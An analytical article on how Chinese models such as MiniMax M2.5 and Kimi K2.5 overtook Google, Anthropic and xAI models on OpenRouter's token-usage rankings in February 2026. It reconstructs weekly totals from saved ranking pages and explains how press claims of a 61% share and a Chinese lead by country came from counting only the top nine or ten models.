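# How Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models lost the top ranks on OpenRouter in February 2026

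## What is OpenRouter, and what do its rankings count?

OpenRouter is an online service that gives software developers access to hundreds of artificial intelligence (AI) models from many companies. It publishes a ranking of the models by how much text each one processes. In January 2026, models from the US companies Google, Anthropic and xAI held most of the top places. Chinese models took those places in February. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* of about February 22, four of the top five models came from Chinese companies, and M2.5, from the company MiniMax, was far ahead of the rest.

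OpenRouter's data cover only the traffic that passes through OpenRouter, but some news coverage presented the change in its rankings as a change in AI use worldwide. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, used the data to report that Chinese models had passed US ones in "global token usage". Several of the rules behind the data are also easy to misread.

### One account for hundreds of models

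A program uses a model through an application programming interface, or API, rather than a chat window. For instance, a podcast-editing app can send the transcript of a recording to a model through an API and show the customer the summary that comes back. A developer who wanted to try models from Google, Anthropic and MiniMax would ordinarily open three accounts, write code for three APIs and pay three bills. OpenRouter offers one account, one API and one bill for all of them.

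Developers pay in advance by buying credits. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee (at least $0.80) on each credit purchase and adds no markup to the price set by the company that runs the model.

Alex Atallah and Louis Vichy founded the company in 2023. Marks (2026) reports in *OpenRouter*, a company profile from Contrary Research, that the service had over 5 million developers in December 2025 and over 8 million in August 2026. That August, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for a reported $7.5 billion. Marks also gives annualized revenue of $10 million in October 2025 and $50 million in April 2026. If nearly all of that came from the 5.5% fee, customers were spending roughly $180 million a year on models in October and $900 million in April, with the February 2026 rate somewhere in between.

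Easy switching between models is the feature that matters most for the rankings. A developer names the model in a single line of code and can switch to a competitor's model in seconds by replacing that name. A new model can therefore climb the ranking within days of its release and fall just as quickly.

### From an app to the ranking

An agent is software that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a multi-step task. If a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, for example, it might have the model read the faulty file, propose a change, look at the test results and revise the change if a test fails. Each call is a separate request, and all of them take the same path.

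The agent sends OpenRouter the developer's key, the name of a model and a prompt, which is the text for the model to work on (here, instructions and a good deal of code). OpenRouter then picks a company to run the model. Few companies offer a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, because Anthropic controls who may do so. Many can offer an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's V3, because anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training produced. Any company with the hardware can host the model and set its own price for access. In February 2026 OpenRouter still sent most traffic to the cheapest host. It didn't change its router to weigh speed and reliability alongside price until November. If a host returns an error, OpenRouter tries the next one.

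The host runs the model and sends back the completion, which is the text the model generated, with a count of tokens. Tokens are the units of text that models process and developers pay for. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word may be several. OpenRouter deducts the cost from the developer's credits and passes the completion to the agent. It records the time, the model and the token counts, but by default it doesn't keep the text. *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter* (Willison, 2025) explained that an app can identify itself in two headers of its request, and OpenRouter then adds the tokens to that app's total. OpenRouter uses these totals to publish a list of top apps beside its list of top models, but the list includes only apps that choose to identify themselves.

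Finally, OpenRouter adds the tokens to the model's total for the day. A call with a 20,000-token prompt and a 400-token completion adds 20,400. If the agent needed ten calls of that size to fix one bug, they add 204,000.

Those sizes are realistic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that the average prompt had grown to over 6,000 tokens and the average completion to about 400. Programming requests routinely had more than 20,000 tokens of input. About 94% of the tokens in an average request are therefore input, so the ranking mostly measures how much text is sent to models.

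### Which rules applied in February 2026?

The ranking page now has a section on how OpenRouter measures use, but the copy from about February 22 does not. The rules that people cite today come from later versions, an early one being OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with data to September 6, 2026. Finding out which of these rules applied in February takes some checking, and an older copy, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* of January 5, 2026, helps.

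| Rule | Evidence from February 2026 or before | Later documentation |
|---|---|---|
| A model's total is prompt plus completion tokens | No definition on the page, but Aubakirova and colleagues used this sum in December 2025 | Explicit by September 2026 |
| Free and paid variants have separate entries | Visible in the lists of both January and February | Explicit by September 2026 |
| A "week" is the last seven complete days, in UTC (universal time) | The page promised only "weekly usage" | Explicit by September 2026 |
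| Private requests do not count | None | Explicit by September 2026 |
| Charts name nine entries and group the rest as "Others" | Visible in several charts in January | Explicit for the main chart by October 2026 |
| Market share means share of requests | The page showed share of tokens instead | Requests by mid-September 2026 |

OpenRouter's *Data API*, the documentation for a service that supplies the ranking data in machine-readable form, also defines the total as prompt plus completion tokens. The dataset goes back to January 1, 2025, so the February 2026 totals probably follow the same definition. According to the documentation, OpenRouter may restate figures, so a number downloaded today may not match a screenshot from February.

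OpenRouter now excludes private models, private endpoints and requests under a zero-data-retention policy from its rankings. Under such a policy, nobody routinely stores the text after processing. OpenRouter does not publish how much traffic these exclusions remove. Companies with confidential data have the most reason to choose zero data retention, and if they also prefer particular models, the public ranking understates the use of those models. The February page does not show whether the exclusions already applied.

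OpenRouter lists free variants of models separately, which can change the order of the rankings. In late October 2026, the free version of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash ranked fourth for the week with 12.6 trillion tokens, behind a model with 13.8 trillion. The paid version had another 1.47 trillion, so the two combined would have ranked third. Country totals based on the top ten have the same problem, because they leave out a variant that ranks just below tenth.

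OpenRouter's leaderboard covers the seven complete days before the reader looks at it. This mostly causes trouble in comparisons with press reports, which often quote totals for Monday to Sunday. Two correct totals from the same week can differ widely when a model's traffic grows quickly. M2.5's traffic, for example, nearly tripled within a few days in February.

The limit of nine names on OpenRouter's main chart matters less. In September OpenRouter wrote that the chart grouped models outside the top ten, and by October it wrote that the chart named nine. Under either description, the chart leaves most models unnamed.

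The change in the market-share chart is the one most likely to mislead. In January and February 2026, the chart compared companies by tokens. By mid-September, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) compared them by text requests, so a one-line question counted as much as a prompt containing a whole codebase. Market shares from early 2026 therefore can't be compared directly with those from the autumn. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* of mid-November 2026, for example, Google had the third-largest share of requests, at 13.6%, but none of the ten models with the most tokens.

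Comparisons of token counts are also imprecise under any counting rule, because the counts come from the companies that serve the models and each model family divides text into tokens differently. The same page can be a different number of tokens for Claude than for Gemini, and OpenRouter cautions that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable. This could plausibly reverse the order of two adjacent models in the rankings, but it is a poor explanation for M2.5's lead of about three to one over Google's best-placed model in late February.

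### What a token total leaves out

A token total measures how much text is processed, not how many people use a model. An agent working overnight on one person's project can process more text than thousands of people asking short questions.

The rankings don't measure revenue either. Free variants of models add to the token counts but bring in no revenue, and the prices of paid models differ widely. In data from Aubakirova and colleagues, customers paid about $1.94 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and about $0.15 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, after discounts for reused text. Both models were heavily used, but Claude Sonnet 4 brought in about thirteen times as much per token.

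Token totals are an imperfect measure of quality. Developers choose models partly for how well they work, so heavy use over a long period is some evidence that a model is good enough for its price. But many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and those tokens count as part of the completion. If two models solve the same problem equally well, the one that uses more tokens gets the higher total.

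The totals also leave out usage outside OpenRouter. The large US companies get far more of their traffic through direct channels, meaning their own APIs, apps and subscriptions and their contracts through cloud providers, than through OpenRouter. Models that people run on their own computers are missing too. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a critique on Mozilla.ai's blog, objected that this makes the smallest open-weight models invisible in OpenRouter's data. Aubakirova and colleagues concede the point for small models but still call the platform a "representative lens" on the use of AI. Their position deserves some caution because they work for OpenRouter and for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which co-led an investment in OpenRouter announced in June 2025.

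### Who uses it?

Their study is nonetheless the best available account of OpenRouter's customers. It draws on records of billions of requests over about two years, though most of the analysis covers November 3, 2024 to November 30, 2025. The authors had access to metadata such as the time, model, host and token counts, but not to prompts or completions. They labeled a model open if its weights were public and closed if not, and Chinese if an organization in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong developed it.

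The study sorted usage by type of task with a Google text classifier, which OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of prompts and responses, all from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier uses at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. That is enough for a short question, but it covers only about the opening paragraph of a 20,000-token coding request, so the label depends on what that paragraph contains. The study's figures on types of task are therefore much less reliable than its token totals.

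The study assigned usage to countries by each account's billing location. Its online version, OpenRouter's *State of AI*, lists the United States first with 47.17% of tokens, followed by Singapore with 9.21%, Germany with 7.51% and China with 6.01%. National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, reported the US and Chinese figures as shares of users rather than tokens. OpenRouter has not published the split of users, which could look quite different if American customers use more or fewer tokens on average than Chinese ones.

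The figures are approximate even as shares of tokens. Some customers pay through a third party, and a multinational company may put the work of several countries on one account. Singapore ranks ahead of China, which suggests that some of this is happening, since many companies from elsewhere in Asia have offices in Singapore, but the study cannot separate them out. The United States and Canada also add up to 49.07% in the list of countries, while all of North America has only 47.22% in the list of continents. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

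The language of the prompts is a rough check on the billing data. English made up 82.87% of tokens and simplified Chinese 4.95%, close to China's share by billing. Chinese programmers may well write prompts in English, so Chinese customers could have made up a larger share than this, but it is hard to believe they were anywhere near a majority.

According to Marks, OpenRouter's customers are mainly individual developers and growing startups, and large enterprises are still a mostly untapped market. Individual developers and startups can usually change models when they like.

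In the February ranking, a "Chinese" model is one developed by a Chinese company. The customer may be in Ohio, and if the model is open-weight, the computer that runs it may be there too. The study's data end two months before Chinese models took the lead, and OpenRouter has published no comparable breakdown by country for February. But if customers in China accounted for about 6% of tokens in 2025, their preference for Chinese models could have produced the new ranking by itself only if their use had grown enormously within weeks. More likely, many of the developers who moved to Chinese models were outside China.

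## What did the rankings show before and during February 2026?

US models led OpenRouter's rankings through 2025 and January 2026. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took first place in the first week of February, and M2.5 passed it mid-month. Chinese models had about 36% of the tokens in the top ten around February 7, 61% around February 22 and 55% around February 25.

These shares are sums of figures from saved copies of OpenRouter's ranking page. No copy shows which days it covers, and two have storage dates months too late, so some of the work below is to establish the dates covered.

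### US models led through January

The *State of AI* study by OpenRouter and a16z found that from November 2024 to November 2025, closed models from outside China averaged 70% of each week's tokens, open-weight models from outside China 13.7%, and Chinese open-weight models 13.0%. The Chinese share rose from 1.2% in one week in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some later weeks, with most of the growth in the second half of 2025. Osawa, a reporter for The Information, wrote in late 2025 that MiniMax's earlier model M2 was already fourth on OpenRouter, behind xAI, Anthropic and Google.

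US companies accounted for most of the use of non-Chinese models. In OpenRouter's *Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of its programming rankings page, xAI had 28.6% of tokens, Google 19.6%, Anthropic 13.2% and OpenAI 9.5%, a total of 71%. The four Chinese companies in the chart had about 17%.

That copy, which shows xAI leading the platform, has a storage date of March 4, 2026, but its data are from the last six weeks of 2025. Its copyright notice ends in 2025, and it includes none of the models that led in February. Its newest dated entry is a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with November 17, 2025 in its identifier.

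Another copy of OpenRouter's rankings has a storage date of April 2, 2026, but it is almost certainly from about January 12. Its leading model is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 isn't listed, which doesn't fit an April date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 552 billion tokens after a 51% change, so if the change was a rise, it had 366 billion the week before. The same calculation gives about 350 billion for MiMo V2 Flash, a free model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, and about 296 billion for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In the January 5 copy, the three models had similar totals of 352, 351 and 291 billion.

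With the dates corrected, the copies from December and January look like this:

| Period | First place | Tenth place | Chinese share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week to about December 22 | Grok Code Fast 1, 518 billion | 164 billion | 14% |
| Week to about January 5 | Grok Code Fast 1, 409 billion | 149 billion | 25% |
| Week to about January 12 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 552 billion | 170 billion | 26% |
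| January as a whole | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.67 trillion | 860 billion | 20% |

Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI, was well ahead in OpenRouter's rankings in December, but its lead was small in the January 5 copy of the rankings. The next four models were within 2 billion tokens of each other, and two of them, DeepSeek V3.2 and the free MiMo V2 Flash, were Chinese. Google had four of the top ten places that week, and xAI and Anthropic had two each.

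The last row shows totals for January, although OpenRouter headed them "weekly usage". They come from a copy saved on January 31, and they are too large for a week but fit a month. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 2.67 trillion tokens in that copy. The copy saved a week later lists only 711 billion for it, and a change of just 6% from the previous week.

OpenAI is a separate case because it had hardly any top ranks left by February, so Chinese models can't have pushed it out of them that month. Its only model in the December list was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in fourth place with 215 billion tokens. It had no model in the top ten around January 5 or January 12. For January as a whole, gpt-oss-120b was tenth, and in the February copies OpenAI had no model in the top ten.

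Developers on OpenRouter were still using OpenAI's models. The company had 9.5% of a day's tokens in the December copy and 8.9% in the one from January 5, which made it the fifth-largest company on the platform. But that use was spread over many models, and a ranking of single models favors companies whose customers concentrate on one or two.

### Three copies from February

The next table shows the top ten models in the rankings OpenRouter published around February 7, 22 and 25. Figures are in billions of tokens per week, and Chinese models are in bold.

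| Rank | About February 7 | About February 22 | About February 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Kimi K2.5**, 856 | **M2.5**, 2,830 | **M2.5**, 2,090 |
| 2 | Gemini 3 Flash, 796 | **Kimi K2.5**, 1,100 | Gemini 3 Flash, 912 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 711 | **GLM-5**, 950 | **Kimi K2.5**, 878 |
| 4 | **DeepSeek V3.2**, 626 | Gemini 3 Flash, 838 | **GLM-5**, 789 |
| 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 415 | **DeepSeek V3.2**, 742 | **DeepSeek V3.2**, 774 |
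| 6 | **MiniMax M2.1**, 404 | Grok 4.1 Fast, 644 | Grok 4.1 Fast, 714 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.5, 403 | Claude Opus 4.6, 628 | Claude Opus 4.6, 629 |
| 8 | Grok Code Fast 1, 322 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 549 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 509 |
| 9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 321 | Trinity Large (free), 444 | Trinity Large (free), 485 |
| 10 | Grok 4.1 Fast, 315 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 437 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 448 |
| Total | 5,169 | 9,162 | 8,228 |
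| Chinese models | 1,886 (36%) | 5,622 (61%) | 4,531 (55%) |

GLM-5 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and Trinity Large from Arcee AI, a US startup. Every model in the table is Chinese or American.

The only list for February 28 is a partial one reported by CGTN. M2.5 still led with about 1.7 trillion tokens, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 997 billion and DeepSeek V3.2 with 798 billion. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 each had more than 600 billion. If the other US models stayed at their February 25 levels, Chinese models had about half of the top ten by then.

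US companies kept more of the list than the headlines implied. They had six of the ten places around February 22, only one fewer than around February 7. But over the same period, the number of Chinese models in the top five rose from two to four.

The traffic a model needed to reach the top ten also rose quickly. Grok Code Fast 1 led the ranking in early January with 409 billion tokens, which wouldn't have been enough for tenth place on February 22. A model could therefore drop out of the top ten without losing any users. Some dropped out because their makers replaced them. MiniMax replaced M2.1 with M2.5, and Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6.

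M2.5 accounts for about half of the rise in the Chinese share. Without MiniMax's models, the Chinese share of the remaining tokens was 31% on February 7, 44% on February 22 and 40% on February 25. So even without M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 would have moved the ranking toward Chinese models, but US models would have kept the larger part of the top ten.

The totals are also very large by 2025 standards. In the *State of AI* study's thirteen months of data, MiniMax's open-weight models processed 1.26 trillion tokens and Moonshot's processed 0.92 trillion. In the week to February 22 alone, M2.5 processed more than twice MiniMax's thirteen-month total, and Kimi K2.5 processed more than Moonshot's. The comparison slightly overstates the new models' gains, because the whole platform had grown and MiniMax had launched M2 only in the last weeks of the study.

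### When did the new models launch?

Most of the models that changed the ranking were only days or weeks old. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) dates Kimi K2.5 and Trinity Large to January 27, and GLM-5 and M2.5 to February 12. OpenRouter's *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) and SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7* also give February 12 for M2.5. Some news reports give February 13, possibly because of the time difference between the United States and China.

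The changes in rank came soon after the launches. Kimi K2.5 ranked first in the copy of the rankings saved eleven days after its release. M2.5 and GLM-5 ranked first and third in the copy saved ten days after their releases.

The launch dates of Anthropic's two new models have to be inferred from their traffic. Claude Opus 4.6 isn't in the February 7 copy of the rankings. Around February 22 it had 628 billion tokens after a change of 24%, so it must have had at least 500 billion in the week of February 8 to 14. That is too much for a model launched late in that week, so it launched no later than about February 8 or 9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tenth around February 25 with 448 billion tokens after a rise of 7,597%, which means it had only about 6 billion the week before. It probably became available on February 17 or very shortly before.

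Raschka lists ten open-weight releases between January 27 and February 17, most of them from Chinese developers. Only four reached the top ten in these copies of the rankings. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, released on February 15, was not among them.

### Why M2.5 has so many different totals

Reports from the second half of February give at least six different token totals for M2.5. Mordi, in an undated article on the website Aigazine, gives 3.07 trillion. Gülen's (2026) *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* and an Aigazine article by Ullah both give 2.45 trillion. KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage*, a brief item published on February 26, gives 4.55 trillion for the month so far. The other three totals are in OpenRouter's copies and CGTN's report.

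All six can be correct, because M2.5's traffic rose and fell very fast and each total covers different days:

| M2.5's tokens | Source | Likely period |
|---|---|---|
| 3.07 trillion | Mordi | A week ending a day or two before February 21 |
| 2.83 trillion | OpenRouter | February 15–21 |
| 2.45 trillion | Gülen, Ullah | Monday to Sunday, February 16–22 |
| 2.09 trillion | OpenRouter | February 18–24 |
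| 1.7 trillion | CGTN | A week ending about February 27 |
| 4.55 trillion | KrASIA | February 12 to about February 24 |

The two saved OpenRouter pages overlap by four days, and their figures and percentage changes are enough to reconstruct M2.5's first two weeks. However, the pages don't show plus or minus signs. A change of more than 100% must be a rise, since nothing can fall by more than 100%, but a smaller change could be a rise or a fall.

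Around February 22, M2.5's weekly total was 2.83 trillion tokens, up 197%. The previous week's total was therefore 0.95 trillion, all from February 12 to 14, because the model didn't exist before then. Around February 25, the weekly total was 2.09 trillion after a change of 15%. If that change was a fall, the total for February 11 to 17 was 2.46 trillion. Subtracting the overlaps gives 1.51 trillion for February 15 to 17, 1.32 trillion for February 18 to 21 and 0.77 trillion for February 22 to 24.

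These four amounts add up to 4.55 trillion, exactly KrASIA's total. If the 15% had been a rise, they would add up to 3.9 trillion. The match is good evidence that M2.5's usage was already falling, and that OpenRouter's "week" in February meant the previous seven days, as its later documentation states.

M2.5 peaked at about 500 billion tokens a day between February 15 and 17. A week later, it was down to about 255 billion a day. For comparison, all models on OpenRouter together processed a little over 1 trillion a day in late November 2025. Two coding tools were offering M2.5 for free during the peak, so the peak is a poor guide to how much developers would have used the model at full price.

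The reconstruction also accounts for the remaining press figures. It gives roughly 3 trillion tokens for a seven-day period starting on February 13 or 14, close to Mordi's 3.07 trillion. Mordi's totals for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 (1.16 and 1.03 trillion) are slightly above their totals on February 22, as expected if usage of both models had already peaked. The reconstruction gives about 2.6 trillion for the calendar week of February 16 to 22, slightly more than the 2.45 trillion in the press. The difference is small enough to come from rounding and uncertainty about the hour at which each copy was current.

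Mordi describes the 3.07 trillion as tokens "generated", which is a mistake, since OpenRouter's totals include prompts.

The sign is also missing for Kimi K2.5. Gülen wrote that its use "declined 20%" in the week when it had more than a trillion tokens, but OpenRouter's saved page shows only "20%", which could be a rise or a fall. Gülen was probably right. A 20% rise to 1.1 trillion would put Kimi's total for February 1 to 24 at roughly 3.3 trillion, and a 20% fall would put it at roughly 3.8 trillion, which is closer to KrASIA's figure of 4.02 trillion for about the same period. Kimi K2.5 had therefore probably already peaked when M2.5 passed it.

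### Did Chinese models have 61% of OpenRouter?

Gülen's article calculates the 61% by dividing 5.3 trillion tokens by the 8.7 trillion that the top ten models processed. Both numbers exclude models below tenth place. The headline calls the result a "market share on OpenRouter", and the article begins by calling it a share of total token consumption, but no published total supports either description.

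The 61% share of the top ten is well supported. OpenRouter's copy from about February 22 also gives 61% (5.62 trillion out of 9.16 trillion tokens), for a period that starts and ends a day earlier. The details in the press reports are less reliable. Gülen gives GLM-5 780 billion tokens, while Ullah gives it 881 billion. Only Ullah's figure fits the total of 5.3 trillion, because it leaves about 760 billion for DeepSeek V3.2, which is between the 742 and 774 billion in OpenRouter's copies. Gülen's figure would leave 860 billion. The percentage changes in Gülen's article (197%, 20% and 158% for the first three models) match those in OpenRouter's copy of February 22, but the token totals don't, so the article apparently combines changes from one seven-day period with totals from another.

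The 61% also can't be combined with the 1.7 trillion tokens that CGTN reported for M2.5, because the 61% is for the week of February 16 to 22 and the 1.7 trillion is for the days after it, when M2.5 had lost about a third of its traffic. In CGTN's list, DeepSeek V3.2 was third with 798 billion tokens, so Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 must each have had fewer. The four Chinese models therefore had at most 4.1 trillion tokens in total, far below 5.3 trillion.

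Chinese models in the top ten accounted for 5.3 trillion tokens. That is 44% of the platform's weekly total if the total was about 12.1 trillion, as Gülen gives it, or 38% if it was 13.95 trillion, another reported figure. The share for all Chinese models would be higher in either case, because some models below the top ten were also Chinese.

The larger total looks more plausible, although the evidence is thin. A forum commenter, humanspiral, put the whole platform at 10 trillion tokens in the week of February 2. The top ten models had about 5.2 trillion around then, which leaves 4.8 trillion for all the others. If the platform total was 13.95 trillion two weeks later, usage of the other models had grown slightly, to 5.25 trillion. If it was 12.1 trillion, their usage had fallen by almost a third while the platform grew. That is possible if many developers left smaller models for M2.5, but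 it would be a large change in two weeks.

Chinese models could still have had more than half of all tokens, but they would have needed about 22% of the tokens below the top ten if the platform total was 12.1 trillion, or about 32% if it was 13.95 trillion. The copy from January 5 gives a rough idea of how likely this was, because it has a chart of one day's tokens by company as well as the weekly top ten. If that day was typical, Chinese companies had between 21% and 44% of the tokens outside the top ten. The range is wide because the chart groups smaller companies, including MiniMax and Moonshot, under "others". A narrow Chinese majority in the week of February 16 to 22 is quite possible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. To have 61% of the whole platform, Chinese models would have needed about 61% of the tokens below the top ten too, under either total, which is well above the January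 range.

### Where "China overtakes the US" came from

The other widely repeated numbers are token totals by country. The earliest source here to report them is GMT8 Press' *China's AI usage surpasses the United States for the first time* (2026), a news flash of February 26. It reports 4.12 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 2.94 trillion for US models from February 9 to 15, then 5.16 trillion and 2.7 trillion from February 16 to 22.

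GMT8 Press names only OpenRouter as its source, but CGTN credits the second pair of totals to National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper. Other outlets repeated the numbers within two days. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US* took them from Sing Tao Daily, a Hong Kong newspaper. TVB News' *China's AI models surpass US on usage rankings for the first time* (2026) described them as "worldwide use". It also dated the first Chinese lead to the week of February 16 to 22, a week later than GMT8 Press did.

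OpenRouter publishes totals for models and companies, not countries, so a country's total depends on which models someone chooses to add up. Two reports on later weeks describe the method. Lv's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (2026) and Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed* (2026) both base their totals on the nine most-used models, the same number that OpenRouter's main chart lists by name.

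The February totals seem to come from a similarly short list. Around February 22, the four US models in OpenRouter's top eight (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) totaled 2.66 trillion tokens, very close to the 2.7 trillion the press reported for the United States. Adding Trinity Large and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in ninth and tenth place, brings the US total to 3.54 trillion. The Chinese models were still well ahead, so the claim that they led among the most-used models holds. But a US total that covers only a handful of models can fall from one week to the next because a model left the list, even if developers use US models as much as before.

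## Did use of US models fall, or only their share?

For the most popular US models, only the share fell. The US models in OpenRouter's top ten processed 3.28 trillion tokens in the week to about February 7, 3.54 trillion in the week to February 22 and 3.70 trillion in the week to February 25. Between the first two dates, their share of the top ten dropped from 64% to 39% because Chinese models rose from 1.89 to 5.62 trillion tokens. If the US total had not changed, the share would have dropped to 37%.

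The country totals in the press also show US models' volume falling 8%, from 2.94 trillion tokens in the week of February 9–15 to 2.7 trillion in the week of February 16–22. This is probably due to a change in which models the press counted.

It is harder to say whether US models as a whole lost use, because hundreds of them were too small for the top ten.

### Where the press totals probably came from

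National Business Daily, the newspaper that CGTN credited for the second pair of totals, still publishes such figures, but the later ones clearly omit many models. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) cites the newspaper's figures for October 5 to 11, which show 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for US models, out of 172 trillion. The remaining 66 trillion, more than a third of the total, are not attributed to either country. Few popular models come from other countries, so most of those tokens must belong to Chinese and US models that the newspaper did not count. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, from November, gives its totals for the "top nine models".

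A list of nine comes close to explaining the February totals too. The copies of OpenRouter's ranking from February 22 and 25 give each model's tokens for the week and the percentage change, from which one can work out the week before. Interpolating between those weeks gives estimates for the two calendar weeks in the press, here in trillions of tokens:

| | February 9–15 | February 16–22 |
|---|---|---|
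| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together | 2.49 | 2.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 to 0.45 | about 0.44 |
| Trinity Large (free) | about 0.44 | about 0.46 |
| US total in the press | 2.94 | 2.70 |

The 8% fall reported in the press probably came from counting five US models in the first week and only four in the second. The four large models plus Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.92 to 2.94 trillion tokens in the first week, and the four large models alone had 2.69 trillion in the second. Both sums almost exactly match the press totals. Use of the same four models grew by about 8% between the two weeks.

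By the same method, four Chinese models (M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2) had roughly 4.0 and 5.3 trillion tokens in the two weeks, close to the 4.12 and 5.16 trillion, respectively, reported in the press. Adding the five US models makes nine in the first week. In the second week, the ninth model would have been Arcee AI's Trinity Large. Including it would have brought the US total to about 3.15 trillion, so whoever added up the numbers must have left it out, perhaps because Arcee is little known.

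This is an inference, and National Business Daily may have used another rule. The estimates also depend on whether each model's use rose or fell, which OpenRouter's saved pages don't show because they omit the plus or minus sign. For three of the four large models, only one choice gives a believable path from week to week: Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rose and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell. Claude Opus 4.6 is less certain because it had launched only days earlier and could have been either growing or coming down from a launch peak. If its use fell, the total for the four models went from about 2.74 to 2.69 trillion tokens, a 2% fall, and no combination of them matches the press total for the first week. A rise is therefore the better guess, but even if its use fell, most of the reported fall disappears.

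### How a top-ten list hides use

The press count of US models fell by one between two weeks. Over the month, OpenRouter's top ten lost several US models as the number of tokens needed for tenth place rose. The next table shows the total tokens, in billions, for each US company's models in the top ten, with the number of models in parentheses. It starts with the copy of OpenRouter's ranking from about January 12.

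| | About January 12 | About February 7 | About February 22 | About February 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,016 (3) | 1,532 (3) | 1,275 (2) | 912 (1) |
| Anthropic | 954 (2) | 1,114 (2) | 1,177 (2) | 1,586 (3) |
| xAI | 655 (2) | 637 (2) | 644 (1) | 714 (1) |
| Arcee AI | none | none | 444 (1) | 485 (1) |
| All US models in the top ten | 2,625 (7) | 3,283 (7) | 3,540 (6) | 3,697 (6) |
| Tokens of the tenth model | 170 | 315 | 437 | 448 |

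By this count, which covers only the top ten models, Google's use fell 40% between February 7 and 25. The count would have fallen even if traffic to Google's models had not changed, because the tenth model's traffic rose from 315 billion tokens to 448 billion. Around February 7, Gemini 3 Flash had 796 billion tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 415 billion and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had 321 billion, for a total of 1,532 billion. With the same traffic on February 25, only Gemini 3 Flash would have made the list, and Google's counted use would have fallen 48% to 796 billion.

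Because of the same effect, one can't tell from the ranking how far a company has declined without knowing what happened to the models that left it. The effect can also hide a decline, because a model that drops to eleventh place is absent from the ranking, just like one that nobody uses any more.

### Google, Anthropic and xAI

Google's real numbers were close to the example. Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 415 to 437 billion tokens, just enough for tenth place around February 22. Three days later it had dropped off the list. The two weekly totals share four days, so its traffic can't have collapsed in between. It had probably slipped to eleventh or twelfth place, behind the new Claude Sonnet 4.6.

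Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was already off the list by February 22. Its absence means only that it had fewer than 437 billion tokens, so it could have grown by a third since February 7 and still been off the list. If Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near 437 billion, Flash Lite needed only about 183 billion, a little over half its earlier traffic, for the three Google models to have as much combined traffic on February 25 as on February 7. It most likely had that much, though this can't be confirmed from the ranking.

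Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest example of a Google model whose use grew even as it lost rank. It fell behind Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 for a while, losing second place, but over the same period it gained users or got more work from existing ones. It rose from 397 billion tokens around January 12 to 796, 838 and 912 billion in the three February copies, then to 997 billion in CGTN's figures for the end of the month. There was probably a small dip along the way, since the percentage in the February 22 copy implies about 762 billion for February 8 to 14.

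Anthropic's counted use rose by 42% between February 7 and 25, with almost all of the increase in the last few days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined steadily, from 711 billion tokens to about 638, 549 and then 509 billion. Some of its users must have moved to newer Claude models. The timing suggests that switching to Sonnet 4.6 doesn't explain the whole decline, because Sonnet 4.5 had lost about a tenth of its tokens before Sonnet 4.6 came out. The users who left before then may have gone to Opus 4.6 or to a Chinese model.

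In the copy of OpenRouter's ranking from February 25, Sonnet 4.6 had gained about 440 billion tokens on the week before, while Sonnet 4.5 had lost about 110 billion. So at most a quarter of Sonnet 4.6's gain can have come directly from Sonnet 4.5, although tokens are an imperfect measure because a newer model may read or write more to do the same job. Opus 4.5 had 403 billion tokens on February 7 and then left the list, probably because Opus 4.6 replaced it.

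xAI had one model on the list in late February instead of two. Grok Code Fast 1, which had led the platform in December, was already declining in January and early February, from 411 to 322 billion tokens. But Grok 4.1 Fast more than doubled, from 315 billion on February 7 to 714 billion on February 25. That is more than both models had together on February 7, so xAI came out ahead on these two models even if nobody was using Grok Code Fast 1 any more.

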